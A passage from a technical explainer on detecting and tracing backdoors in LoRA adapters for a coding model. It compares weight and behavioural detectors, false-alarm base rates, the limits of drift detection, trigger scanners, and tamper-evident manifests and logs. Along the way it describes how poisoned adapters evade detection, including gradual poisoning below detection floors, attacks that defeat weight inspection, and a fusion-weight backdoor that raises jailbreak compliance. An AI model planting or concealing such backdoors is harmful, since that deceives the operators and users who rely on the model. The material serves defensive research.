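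The variation still separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold from rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An adapter's settings file normally states its rank, so a firm can choose the right threshold if it has calibrated one for that rank. On the Llama model, the variation hardly separated the two groups, while the average size separated them perfectly. That test had three adapters on each side, and random scores would perfectly separate groups that small one time in 20.

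These results also conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Lelle found that size was informative and concentration was close to useless, while they found nearly the opposite. The comparison groups may explain the difference. Lelle's adapters all did the same task, so a little poison could be detectable as a small increase in size. The clean adapters in the other study did eight different tasks, which probably made their sizes vary much more.

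The two detectors also examined different matrices. To find where a backdoor operated, Lelle replaced part of a poisoned adapter's activity with a clean adapter's. Replacing the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the ASR from 73.3% to 3.3%, while doing the same for an attention matrix never brought it below 46.7%. The experiment used only one poisoned adapter, but it is another reason not to rely on a detector that ignores the feed-forward layers.

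### Why a good detector can still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose that a public hub holds 100,000 adapters and that 10 of them are poisoned. The hub screens them all with a detector that catches 95% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

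The hub would flag 9 or 10 poisoned adapters and about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned. The detector would still narrow the search, because a flagged adapter would be about 94 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. But this evidence alone would not justify accusing a publisher.

A second test would help if it made different mistakes. A detector with the same error rates, run only on the flagged adapters, would still flag about 9 poisoned and 10 clean ones if its errors were independent of the first detector's. If the same unusual but harmless adapters triggered both detectors, far more false alarms would remain. Lelle suggests flagging an adapter if either the weight test or the behavioural test raises an alarm, which catches more backdoors but also adds false alarms.

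To get no more false alarms than real finds from a single test, the hub would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate would require testing about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. The studies here tested between 1 and 50 clean adapters per base model for backdoor detection.

Nobody knows how many public adapters are poisoned. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters, of which 13,224 had detailed training records. Only 22 of those 13,224, or 0.2%, combined a rare trigger word with a training technique that can keep behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. These 22 may be harmless, since people use the same combination to teach a model a particular face or object. If 0.2% of the hub's adapters were poisoned, there would be 200 to find, and about 16% of the screening alarms would be correct.

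The coding firm has an easier decision than the hub because, when choosing a download, it can reject a flagged adapter and take another, which will usually be safer than trying to purify the first. If it screens its own monthly releases with a detector that has a 1% false alarm rate, it should expect a false alarm about once every eight years, as long as it recalibrates the detector whenever its training changes. It also has to screen the combinations of adapters it runs, because adapters that are harmful only together can each pass when screened alone.

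## Can drift detection find a backdoor that persists?

Drift detection measures changes between two versions of a model, so it can't find a backdoor that stays the same. If the coding firm's January and February adapters contain the same backdoor, comparing them can't reveal it, even if the test includes the trigger. For example, if both adapters give the attacker's answer to a triggered prompt with 99% probability, the KL divergence on that prompt is zero.

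A clean model might give the attacker's answer a probability of 1%. On the same prompt, the divergence between that model and the poisoned one is about 4.5 nats, which would be easy to detect. A comparison can therefore detect the release that introduced the backdoor, but not the later releases that kept it. It would also raise an alarm if retraining removed the backdoor, because the divergence is just as large in that direction. A firm that started with a poisoned model might then reject its first clean version.

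Drift detection is therefore better suited to catching a backdoor when it is inserted than to finding one that has persisted. A firm can partly compensate for this by comparing each release with an older version it trusts, but this works only if several other conditions are also met.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that drift detection can find a backdoor depends on five premises:

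1. The baseline is clean.
2. The backdoor makes the new version differ from the baseline.
3. The difference affects something that the firm measures.
4. The firm can tell this difference from the effects of ordinary updating.
5. The measurements are truthful, and they come from the model in use.

If any of the first three is false, the firm sees no sign of the backdoor. If only the fourth is false, it sees the sign but mistakes it for a normal result of training.

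### Four cases

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. The table shows the difference the backdoor itself makes in four cases, assuming the test includes the trigger.

| Case | Compared with the previous release | Compared with a trusted clean version |
|---|---|---|
| The first release was already poisoned | None | Large, if the firm can find a clean version |
| The firm adds a poisoned adapter to a clean model | Large, but only in that release | Large in every release |
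| Poison enters in small steps | Small each time | Grows with each release |
| The firm rebuilds the adapter from the same poisoned data | None, or almost none | Large |

If the first release is poisoned, the first premise is false. The firm could then measure everything else perfectly and still not detect the backdoor, because every later version inherits it from the baseline.

The second case is the most favourable for drift detection because the model without the adapter is a clean baseline, and the adapter makes the new version differ from it. But a coding adapter is supposed to change how the model writes code, so the firm will find differences on most coding prompts, which weakens the fourth premise.

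In the third case, suppose a few poisoned examples enter each month's data. Over five months, the probability of the attacker's answer to a triggered prompt rises from 1% to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 99%. The divergence between consecutive monthly versions never exceeds 0.43 nats, less than a tenth of the 4.5 nats between the first and last versions.

A rebuild can mislead the firm in a different way. Training on the same data plants the same backdoor again, but it starts from new random values, so the new adapter's weights differ from the old ones almost everywhere. The firm might correctly take this as proof that it has got rid of the old adapter and still miss the backdoor. A comparison of the two adapters would show many changes, none of them due to the backdoor.

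The timing of a change can also point to the wrong cause. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning itself. A downloaded model with such a backdoor behaves normally until the firm fine-tunes it. Drift detection might then flag the bad behaviour, but the firm would probably look for the cause in its own training data.

### Finding a clean baseline

The first premise is easiest to meet for an adapter. If the firm trusts its base model, it can switch the adapter off and use the base model as the baseline, no matter how often it has retrained the adapter. A saved release of the adapter is a weaker baseline, because it is clean only if it predates the backdoor, and the firm doesn't know when the backdoor appeared.

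A backdoor in the base model is much harder to find. A model from another developer would be a poor baseline, since two unrelated models differ on almost every prompt. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToxScreen* that defenders often can't assume they have a clean reference model. Someone auditing an open-weight model may have only the finished weights, and the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. The team built about 800 poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test defences under these conditions. They also trained clean controls, which was possible only because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

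### How many prompts would include the trigger?

Even with a clean baseline, the firm has to run a prompt that shows the difference. If a share p of all prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n random prompts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have a 1% chance of including it, the same as the 10,000 distillation prompts discussed earlier. The firm would need about 3 million test prompts for a 95% chance. Even one in a million is a high estimate for an arbitrary string, since perhaps nobody but the attacker would ever type it.

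Running the same reference set every month doesn't improve the odds, because a set that lacks the trigger will lack it every month. Drawing 10,000 new prompts each month would raise the chance to about 11% over a year. The firm would then have to keep the baseline model and run it on every new prompt, because the saved probabilities cover only the old prompts. It would also have to examine the largest changes, not just the average.

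Random prompts are more likely to activate a backdoor if phrases similar to the trigger also work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. If such phrases were 100 times as common as the trigger, 10,000 random prompts would have a 63% chance of including one.

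But this tolerance varies between models. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

A defender can insert candidate triggers into prompts instead of waiting for the real one to appear. Hughes and colleagues tried the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens in about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had put it on the list themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test took about 3.6 million runs per model. To search for a two-token trigger using the same list, a defender would have to try 576 million pairs, each in many prompts.

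In tests, three methods that use gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They instead found strings that made the model comply with harmful requests for unrelated reasons. A model that complies when given many such strings is unusual, so the search might still raise suspicion without identifying the backdoor.

### Changes below the detection floor

Nagaraj proves that some changes escape detection even when the firm has a good reference set. Let δ be the smallest KL divergence that the firm's test can distinguish from noise. For any δ above zero, there is some distance r such that no weight change smaller than r produces a divergence above δ. The proof relies on the fact that a model's probabilities change continuously with its weights. Unchanged weights give a divergence of zero, so a small enough change keeps the divergence below δ.

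The theorem doesn't give the size of r. In a simulation with the 24-weight classifier and a threshold of 0.001 nats, drift detection missed all 20 weight changes of size 0.01 and caught all 20 of size 0.05. These figures can't be applied to a language model.

The theorem also doesn't show that so small a change could hold a working backdoor. A backdoor with a high ASR has a large effect on triggered prompts, so if the firm misses it, the reference set probably lacks the trigger, and a more sensitive test on the same prompts wouldn't help. The floor is more worrying for gradual poisoning with a renewed baseline, because twelve changes that each fall below it could add up to one well above it.

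Nagaraj concludes that someone must also inspect the weights directly from time to time, and suggests setting the schedule by the size of the largest undetectable change. For the classifier in the simulation, that size has no upper limit, because adding the same set of numbers to the weights of every class leaves all the answers unchanged, however large the numbers are. The formula for the schedule therefore needs to exclude such harmless changes, although the case for inspecting the weights doesn't depend on the formula.

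### Telling a backdoor from ordinary training

Comparing a model with a trusted old baseline also picks up the firm's own improvements. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to tell a backdoor from such improvements by examining the weights. The method subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. It doesn't run the suspect model, so it doesn't depend on finding prompts that trigger the backdoor.

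The raw ranking of tokens is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen many of the same responses whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore applies the same calculation to several clean fine-tunes (five are enough) and measures how unusual each token's score in the suspect model is compared with its scores in the clean ones. In an invented example, one token scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 11.8 in the clean fine-tunes, while another scores 9 and averages 4. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the clean fine-tunes, the first token's score is only 0.4 standard deviations above its average, while the second's is 10 above.

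In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest answers, and didn't count finding a decoy as a success. This partly answers the concern that Petrowitsch and colleagues raised about methods that find any phrase a model has learned to recognise.

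At first, changes in the training recipe caused the method to wrongly flag two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled every weight difference to a common size, the method flagged none. Six models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

This approach is better suited to persistent backdoors than month-to-month comparison, because a backdoor that survives retraining is still part of the difference from the base model. In the experiment that most resembled later retraining, the attacker left the early layers out of the poisoned training and then trained them on clean data. The method still identified a trigger token for 10 of the 12 backdoors.

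But two attackers who knew how the method worked defeated it completely. One trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the backdoor still worked every time with no change in the model's ordinary accuracy. Khilar tested full fine-tuning on small models and a synthetic task, so the results may not carry over to a LoRA adapter on a large coding model. The method also finds only a trace of the backdoor, since restoring all the weights it examined to their original values left an ASR of 97%.

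### Measuring the model in use

The fifth premise can fail even if everyone is honest. If the firm tests its February adapter alone but serves it merged with the documentation adapter, or with a different scaling factor, it has measured a model nobody uses. An operator who wants to hide a change can also report measurements from a different model. Outsiders therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the operator, such as attestation (signed evidence of which weights a machine has loaded).

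### Scanners that need no baseline

A scanner can check a model without an older version by comparing its answers with and without a suspected trigger. A backdoor that has survived twelve rounds of retraining may cause no difference between releases, but the model still answers differently when the trigger is present. Zanbaghi and colleagues supplied the trigger themselves, but a scanner has to find it.

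Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger in the model's own output:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 combinations of settings. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Collect the pieces of text that recur in the output.
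3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and score it for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answer moves away from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Some of the poisoned models were trained with LoRA. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of the five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

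The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but its last step has to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. The coding firm would need a score that picks out one unwanted line in an otherwise correct patch. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model later. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

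When a backdoor's trigger is a topic, there may be no phrase for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea the scanner starts from on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test used one group of settings and the scanner uses 510, so the result doesn't show how the full scanner would perform. A trigger based on input length, like the one Wen and colleagues used, also has no phrase to find.

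For topic triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour and tried to work backwards to the situation that causes it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It is also unclear how well the Microsoft scanner would find a backdoor that has persisted through retraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of their models and scanned them without any further training. The scanner's first step depends on the model reproducing poisoned examples, and a year of clean training might make that less likely while leaving the backdoor working. Researchers could test this by scanning the same model before and after each round of clean training.

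### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would defeat any practical test of this kind. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a client who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The contractor can add this backdoor to any classifier and activate it by slightly changing an input.

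If the client can run both the original classifier and the backdoored one, the first two premises hold, but finding even one input on which the classifiers differ would still take an infeasible amount of computing. A larger reference set would not help. The proof covers only detection by running the classifiers, so someone who inspected the weights might still find the backdoor.

The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The contractor runs the normal training algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, one based on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It doesn't cover large language models or adapters.

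Goldwasser and colleagues also describe networks that gradient descent leaves unchanged, so the signature-based backdoor survives if the client trains the classifier further. Comparing the network before and after that training would show no drift. However, a network whose weights never change can't learn anything new, so a firm that retrained it every month would notice that the training had no effect. It is still an open question whether the second kind of backdoor can be made to survive further training.

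These constructions require an attacker who controls the training. An attacker who can only slip labelled examples into someone else's data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through labels can't be both easy for the attacker to install and impossible for a defender to reconstruct. If training on 250 labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with 250 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them about as well. If the secret rule that defines the triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one kind of rule could be both planted and reconstructed, while a harder kind could be neither.

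The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the coding firm doesn't have. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor's rule from detecting that one exists. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when the firm has collected triggered prompts and wants to block new variations.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove even an undetectable backdoor, by analogy with washing hands to remove germs people can't see. It starts with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap around at 100. The program gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random.

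To add 30 and 50 safely without checking whether the program is faulty, the user picks a random number, say 17, and has the program compute 30 + 17 and 50 − 17. The user then has it add the two answers, 47 and 33, which gives 80, so the program never computes 30 + 50 directly. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

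The methods for machine-learning models work in a similar way. To get an answer for one input, the defender runs the suspect model on several random inputs related to it and combines the results. Each random input looks ordinary, so it is unlikely to activate the backdoor, and the final answer is almost the same whether or not the model was poisoned.

The proofs apply only if the right answers roughly follow a simple rule, such as a linear or polynomial function of the input or a shallow decision tree. An attacker who tampers with the model can't break this assumption, because it concerns the task. But no such rule connects a bug report with the right patch, so the coding firm can't use these methods. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that a useful method has to take fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. With the resources for full retraining, the firm can already rebuild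 the adapter on a base model and data it has good reason to trust, which removes even a backdoor it can't detect.

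## Keeping a record of adapter changes that outsiders can verify

The coding firm has to know which files, data and settings went into each release to rebuild an adapter from parts it trusts or compare a release with a clean baseline. After a year of monthly retraining, it may have a dozen adapters, two base models and several merged copies. The record therefore has to cover everything that affects the model. Customers and auditors have to rely on the firm's own account of that history, so they also need a way to tell if the firm has rewritten it.

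### What the record has to contain

The record of one release is its manifest. For an adapter stack, it needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What the firm writes down | What someone could otherwise change or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The hash of every weight file | A poisoned copy under the same name |
| Adapters | The hash of each adapter's weights and settings | A substituted adapter |
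| Starting point | The hash of the version that training started from | Descent from a poisoned release |
| Order and scaling | The order of the adapters and each scaling factor | The strength of one adapter |
| Merge method | The method, its settings and the hash of the result | A switch from plain addition to Ties-Merging |
| Quantisation | The number format, and whether merging came first | Rounding that alters the weights |
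| Tokenizer and prompt template | The hash of each | The text that reaches the model |
| Training data | A commitment, explained below | Examples deleted from the files after an incident |
| Approval | Who approved the release, and when | A release that nobody approved |

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. If the firm quantises the merged weights, rounding may erase small parts of an adapter's correction that would have survived in a separate file. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the prompt template is the fixed text that the serving software puts around a user's message.

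### A change that leaves every adapter file the same

Suppose the firm runs the poisoned coding adapter at a scale of 0.3, where the attacker's answer narrowly lost in the invented merging example. In April, an engineer raises the scale to 0.5 to get better patches. The attacker's answer narrowly won at that scale in the example, so the backdoor starts to work.

The base model and adapter files are identical in March and April, so their hashes match. Only the manifest has changed, with 0.5 replacing 0.3. The firm therefore has to hash the manifest as well as the files it lists. The manifest also needs a fixed layout, because the same entries in a different order would produce a different hash.

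PEFT, a widely used software library for adapters, stores α and r in a small settings file beside the weights, so a hash of the weights file alone would miss a change to α. Hashing both files would detect that change, but not a multiplier set in the serving software.

### Why the list has to include every learned part

Some recent models contain learned parts that a firm could easily leave off the list. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, was released in August 2026 with a memory table of about 51 billion parameters. Short sequences of tokens in the input determine which rows of the table the model retrieves. A small set of other weights, called fusion weights, controls how the retrieved numbers enter the rest of the computation.

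In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in this model by changing only the fusion weights, which are 32.8 million numbers, or 0.019% of the model. A firm that hashed the memory table and the rest of the model, but not the fusion weights, would have found no difference.

The trigger was a meaningless string that made the poisoned model comply more often with harmful requests already wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round its refusals. On 115 HarmBench requests, the poisoned model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. The clean model complied with 3.5% of the triggered requests. The team trained a separate backdoor for AdvBench, a similar test set. On 50 AdvBench requests, the model with that backdoor complied with 64.0% when the trigger was present and none when it was absent.

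Fogel and colleagues call the backdoor persistent, but their tests showed only that it survives saving and loading. They did not train the poisoned models any further. If a firm trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the attention matrices of such a model, the poisoned fusion weights would stay frozen, like any other poisoned weights in a base model.

They propose a manifest, signed by the publisher, that lists the hash of every file in the model. If the memory table is a separate download, the manifest also ties it to the right version of the model. Their checking program accepted the clean Qwen model, rejected the poisoned one and identified the six altered weight arrays. It also rejects models with missing or extra files. The same group has written about backdoors hidden in prompt templates, which is a good reason to hash the templates too.

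### From a hash to a chain

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, called its hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the firm recorded its adapter's hash in January, it can check in June whether the file has changed by hashing it again. A hash posted beside a download gives less protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash as well.

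A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. The firm has to check both that the signature is valid and who made it. Fogel and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a model's files on a mirror site or in a build system and then signs them again. The firm would notice a signature added on a mirror site, because it would come from the wrong key, but would not notice one from the publisher's own compromised build system.

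A signature also remains valid after a better version comes out. If the publisher replaces a poisoned January adapter in February, an attacker can keep handing out the January files with their genuine signature. The firm therefore needs a record of the order of versions, which a hash chain provides by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. Nagaraj defines such a chain for models that keep learning:

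h₀ = Hash(W₀)

h_t = Hash(W_t, h_{t−1}, Hash(B_t))

W_t stands for the weights after update t, and B_t for the data used in that update. If someone changes W₃, h₃ changes. Since h₃ is part of the input to h₄, h₄ changes too, as does every later hash up to the latest one, the tip.

Nagaraj tested this on ten updates to the small classifier described earlier, adding 0.01 to the weights after the third update and recomputing the chain from there. All eight hashes from h₃ to h₁₀ changed.

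In this chain the weights go straight into the hash, so an auditor can't check an entry without that version's full weights. *AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in a log for LoRA training. Each record contains an identifier, a description of the update, the hash of the change in the adapter's weights, the hash of the previous record and the time. An auditor can check the links between records using only these short records. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, logging each training step took 3.4 milliseconds and slowed training by 5.7%. The coding firm only has to log one release a month, so logging would add negligible time.

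### Why an operator can rewrite its own chain

In Nagaraj's test, the simulated attacker changed the third version and recomputed all the later hashes, so the altered chain was internally consistent. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, h₁₀, could detect the change. Nagaraj's proof that the chain reveals tampering assumes that an independent validator holds this hash. If the firm holds the only copy of the chain, it can change an old entry, recompute the later hashes and present the result as its history.

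The checking procedure published by Li and colleagues starts from a trusted first hash and follows the links to the end, but doesn't compare the last hash with one that the auditor saved earlier. A provider that rewrote the log from some point onwards would therefore pass, unless the auditor had saved versions of the model that contradicted the rewritten log. Auditors in their scheme issue certificates that include the latest hash, so an auditor who checked the log against an old certificate would notice the change.

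Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a malicious provider could train a model without any log and later invent a complete, consistent history for it. Their security claims exclude this case. Preventing it would require outside evidence from the time of training, such as entries from a trusted time-stamping service.

The firm therefore has to give the tip to a witness, an independent outside party that keeps the tip and signs the state of the log. If the firm does this at the end of each month, the witness can prove any later change to the entries up to that tip. The firm can still rewrite entries it has recorded since the last tip it sent.

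### Checking one entry among a million

A firm with twelve releases can hand an auditor the whole chain. A public log that many publishers share may hold millions of entries, and a customer who wants to check one adapter shouldn't have to download them all. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. For four entries, the operator builds it like this:

1. Hash each entry, which gives a, b, c and d.
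2. Hash these in pairs, which gives ab = Hash(a, b) and cd = Hash(c, d).
3. Hash the pairs together. The result, Hash(ab, cd), is the root.

To prove that the log contains the third entry, the operator supplies d and ab, which together are called an inclusion proof. The customer hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so 20 levels of pairing have room for 1,048,576 entries, and a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

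The customer also needs to know that the operator hasn't altered or removed older entries. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six, and the new entries have hashes e and f. The new root is Hash(old root, ef), where ef is the hash of e and f together. The operator supplies ef as a consistency proof, and the customer checks that hashing the old root with ef gives the new root. If the operator had changed the second entry, the new tree would not contain the old root, and no such proof would exist. Other tree sizes can require a few more hashes, but the number grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

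The firm can also use a Merkle tree for the training-data commitment in the manifest, by building the tree from its training examples and recording the root. If a suspicious example turns up later, the firm can prove that it was in March's data without revealing the others. To prove that an example was not in the data, a firm using this simple tree would have to show an auditor the full set. If the examples are short or predictable, the firm should add a secret random number to each before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who sees a hash could test guesses until one matches.

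### Split views and witnesses

A log's operator can still deceive people by keeping two trees. Suppose the operator shows an auditor a tree in which the coding firm's February release is a clean adapter, and shows a customer a tree in which that release is a poisoned adapter. The operator only adds entries to each tree, so the auditor and the customer both receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs. This is called a split view, and it stays hidden until somebody compares the two roots.

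This problem arose in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to the logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request. Major browsers reject public certificates that arrive without a log's signed promise to include them. Browsers and others were originally meant to catch split views by exchanging the roots they had seen. But checking afterwards gives an attacker time to act, and an attacker who controls a victim's network connection may be able to block the exchange.

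With cosigning, witnesses check each root before anyone relies on it. The specification *tlog witness* sets out the exchange:

1. The log signs a checkpoint, a short statement of its name, its number of entries and its current root.
2. It sends this to a witness with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness recorded.
3. The witness checks the proof against its own record.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time.

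The witness only has to store the latest checkpoint for each log, so it needs very little space. Two of the witness's signatures from different dates show that every entry in the earlier tree is still in the later one. The related specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone who finds such a pair can use the log's signatures as evidence that it broke this rule.

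The publisher can send the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures with the adapter, and the customer can check them offline. The timestamp in a signature lets the customer refuse an old checkpoint, which limits how long an operator can hide a newer release. According to *tlog cosignature*, clients can prevent split views by requiring a quorum (a minimum number of witness signatures) before they trust an inclusion proof. A newer version, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, also covers signatures on part of a tree.

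A quorum that is too small doesn't prevent a split view. Suppose there are five witnesses and customers require two signatures. The operator can send one tree to witnesses A and B and a different tree to C and D. Both trees collect enough signatures even if all four witnesses are honest, because each witness sees a tree that only grows. If customers require three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one witness, which would have to sign both trees. With n witnesses and a quorum of k, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both trees signed. With five witnesses, that is one for a quorum of three and three for a quorum of four.

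Sigsum, a log design with cosigning built in, lets users decide which witness signatures to require. In one of its examples, a user requires k signatures from a list of ten witnesses, A to J, including one from B. If all users require B's signature and B is honest, the operator can't split the log, whatever k is, but nobody can accept a new checkpoint while B is offline.

Witnesses do not read the entries, so they would sign a checkpoint even if the log contained poisoned adapters. Publishers have to watch the log for releases in their name that they never approved, as website owners do with certificates.

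### What publishers can use now

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It works equally well on an adapter's folder. But the signature covers only what is in the folder, which usually leaves out the base model and any scaling factor set in the serving software. The firm can include this information by saving its stack manifest as a file in the folder before signing.

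A publisher can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a temporary key to that account. The signature goes into Rekor, a public Merkle-tree log. People who download the model can check that it was signed while the certificate was valid, and the account's owner can search the log for signatures that someone else made using the account. Open-source software can pass Rekor's checkpoints to witnesses.

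The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a more general design. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes a system in which a publisher registers a signed statement with a log and gets a receipt. The document covers only software, for simplicity, but the design would work for any kind of product, and the signed statement could be an adapter-stack manifest.

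Model hubs provide some of what a verifiable record needs. Hugging Face, the largest, stores models and adapters in Git, a version-control system that links each version to the one before by a hash. Publishers can choose to sign these versions, but few seem to, since Red Hat observes that people usually share adapters unsigned. Publishers can also collapse the history into a single version, so a user who hasn't kept an old hash has no evidence that the history was longer. An adapter's page and settings file normally name its base model but don't identify the exact weights. Fogel and colleagues add that hubs concentrate on malware and on files that are unsafe to load, so their scans aren't designed to detect altered weights that load normally.

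### Recording individual training examples

A training-data commitment fixes which examples the firm collected, but not when the model used each one or what effect it had. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a research system that records both. It logs each example's entry into the dataset, its role in training or testing, and the training steps that used it. It puts the log entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain, a public ledger with many copies, so that the operator cannot replace the root later.

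FG-Trac estimates effects using versions of the model saved at several points in training. At each point, it computes the inner product of the loss gradients for two examples, as in the earlier analysis of clean training, and then adds up the results. A positive total means that training on one example tends to lower the loss on the other. In one test, a picture of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 with the deer pictures it helped most, and about −1.6 with pictures of frogs, cats and horses. After an incident, the coding firm might use such scores to look for the examples that pushed its model towards a bad patch, though Chen and colleagues didn't try this with poisoned data.

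They measured the cost on an image classifier and on a graph model that classified brain scans:

| Data | Time per epoch without FG-Trac | Time per epoch with it | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 small images | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Brain scans of 871 people (autism) | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| Brain scans of 582 people (ADHD) | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.48 GB |

The image classifier slowed by less than 2%, but an epoch on the brain scans took 2.48 and 2.93 times as long. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests. The autism log took up more than a megabyte per person, and logs grow with the number of examples and epochs. Effect scores require the most computation because the system needs a separate gradient for each training example at every saved point. An adapter has far fewer trainable weights than a full model, which should reduce this overhead, but Chen and colleagues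 tested neither adapters nor language models.

In every run, the root recomputed from the log matched the published one, so nothing in the log had changed since publication. This doesn't show that the log was complete when FG-Trac published the root. Chen and colleagues state that the system doesn't protect against an operator who suppresses entries before then.

### When the recorded adapter is poisoned

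An accurate record of an adapter doesn't show that the adapter is free of backdoors. If the coding firm downloads a poisoned adapter, hashes it correctly, signs the manifest and has five witnesses cosign the log, every check will pass and the backdoor will still work. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their own manifest can't reveal a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it. A manifest also doesn't prove how the firm trained an adapter or which files its servers are running.

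The record becomes useful once someone discovers the backdoor by other means. Suppose a researcher shows, a year after the download, that the original adapter was poisoned. A search for its hash would find only the firms that still use the unchanged file, because even one training step changes the hash, though it may leave the backdoor intact. The coding firm's manifests list the starting point of every release, so the firm can trace all twelve monthly versions, and any model it merged them into, back to the download. If it also kept a record of its deliveries, it can tell its customers which of them received those versions and when the poisoned weights were in use.

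## Auditing the adapter stack after each retraining

After each retraining, the coding firm and its customers have three questions to settle, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

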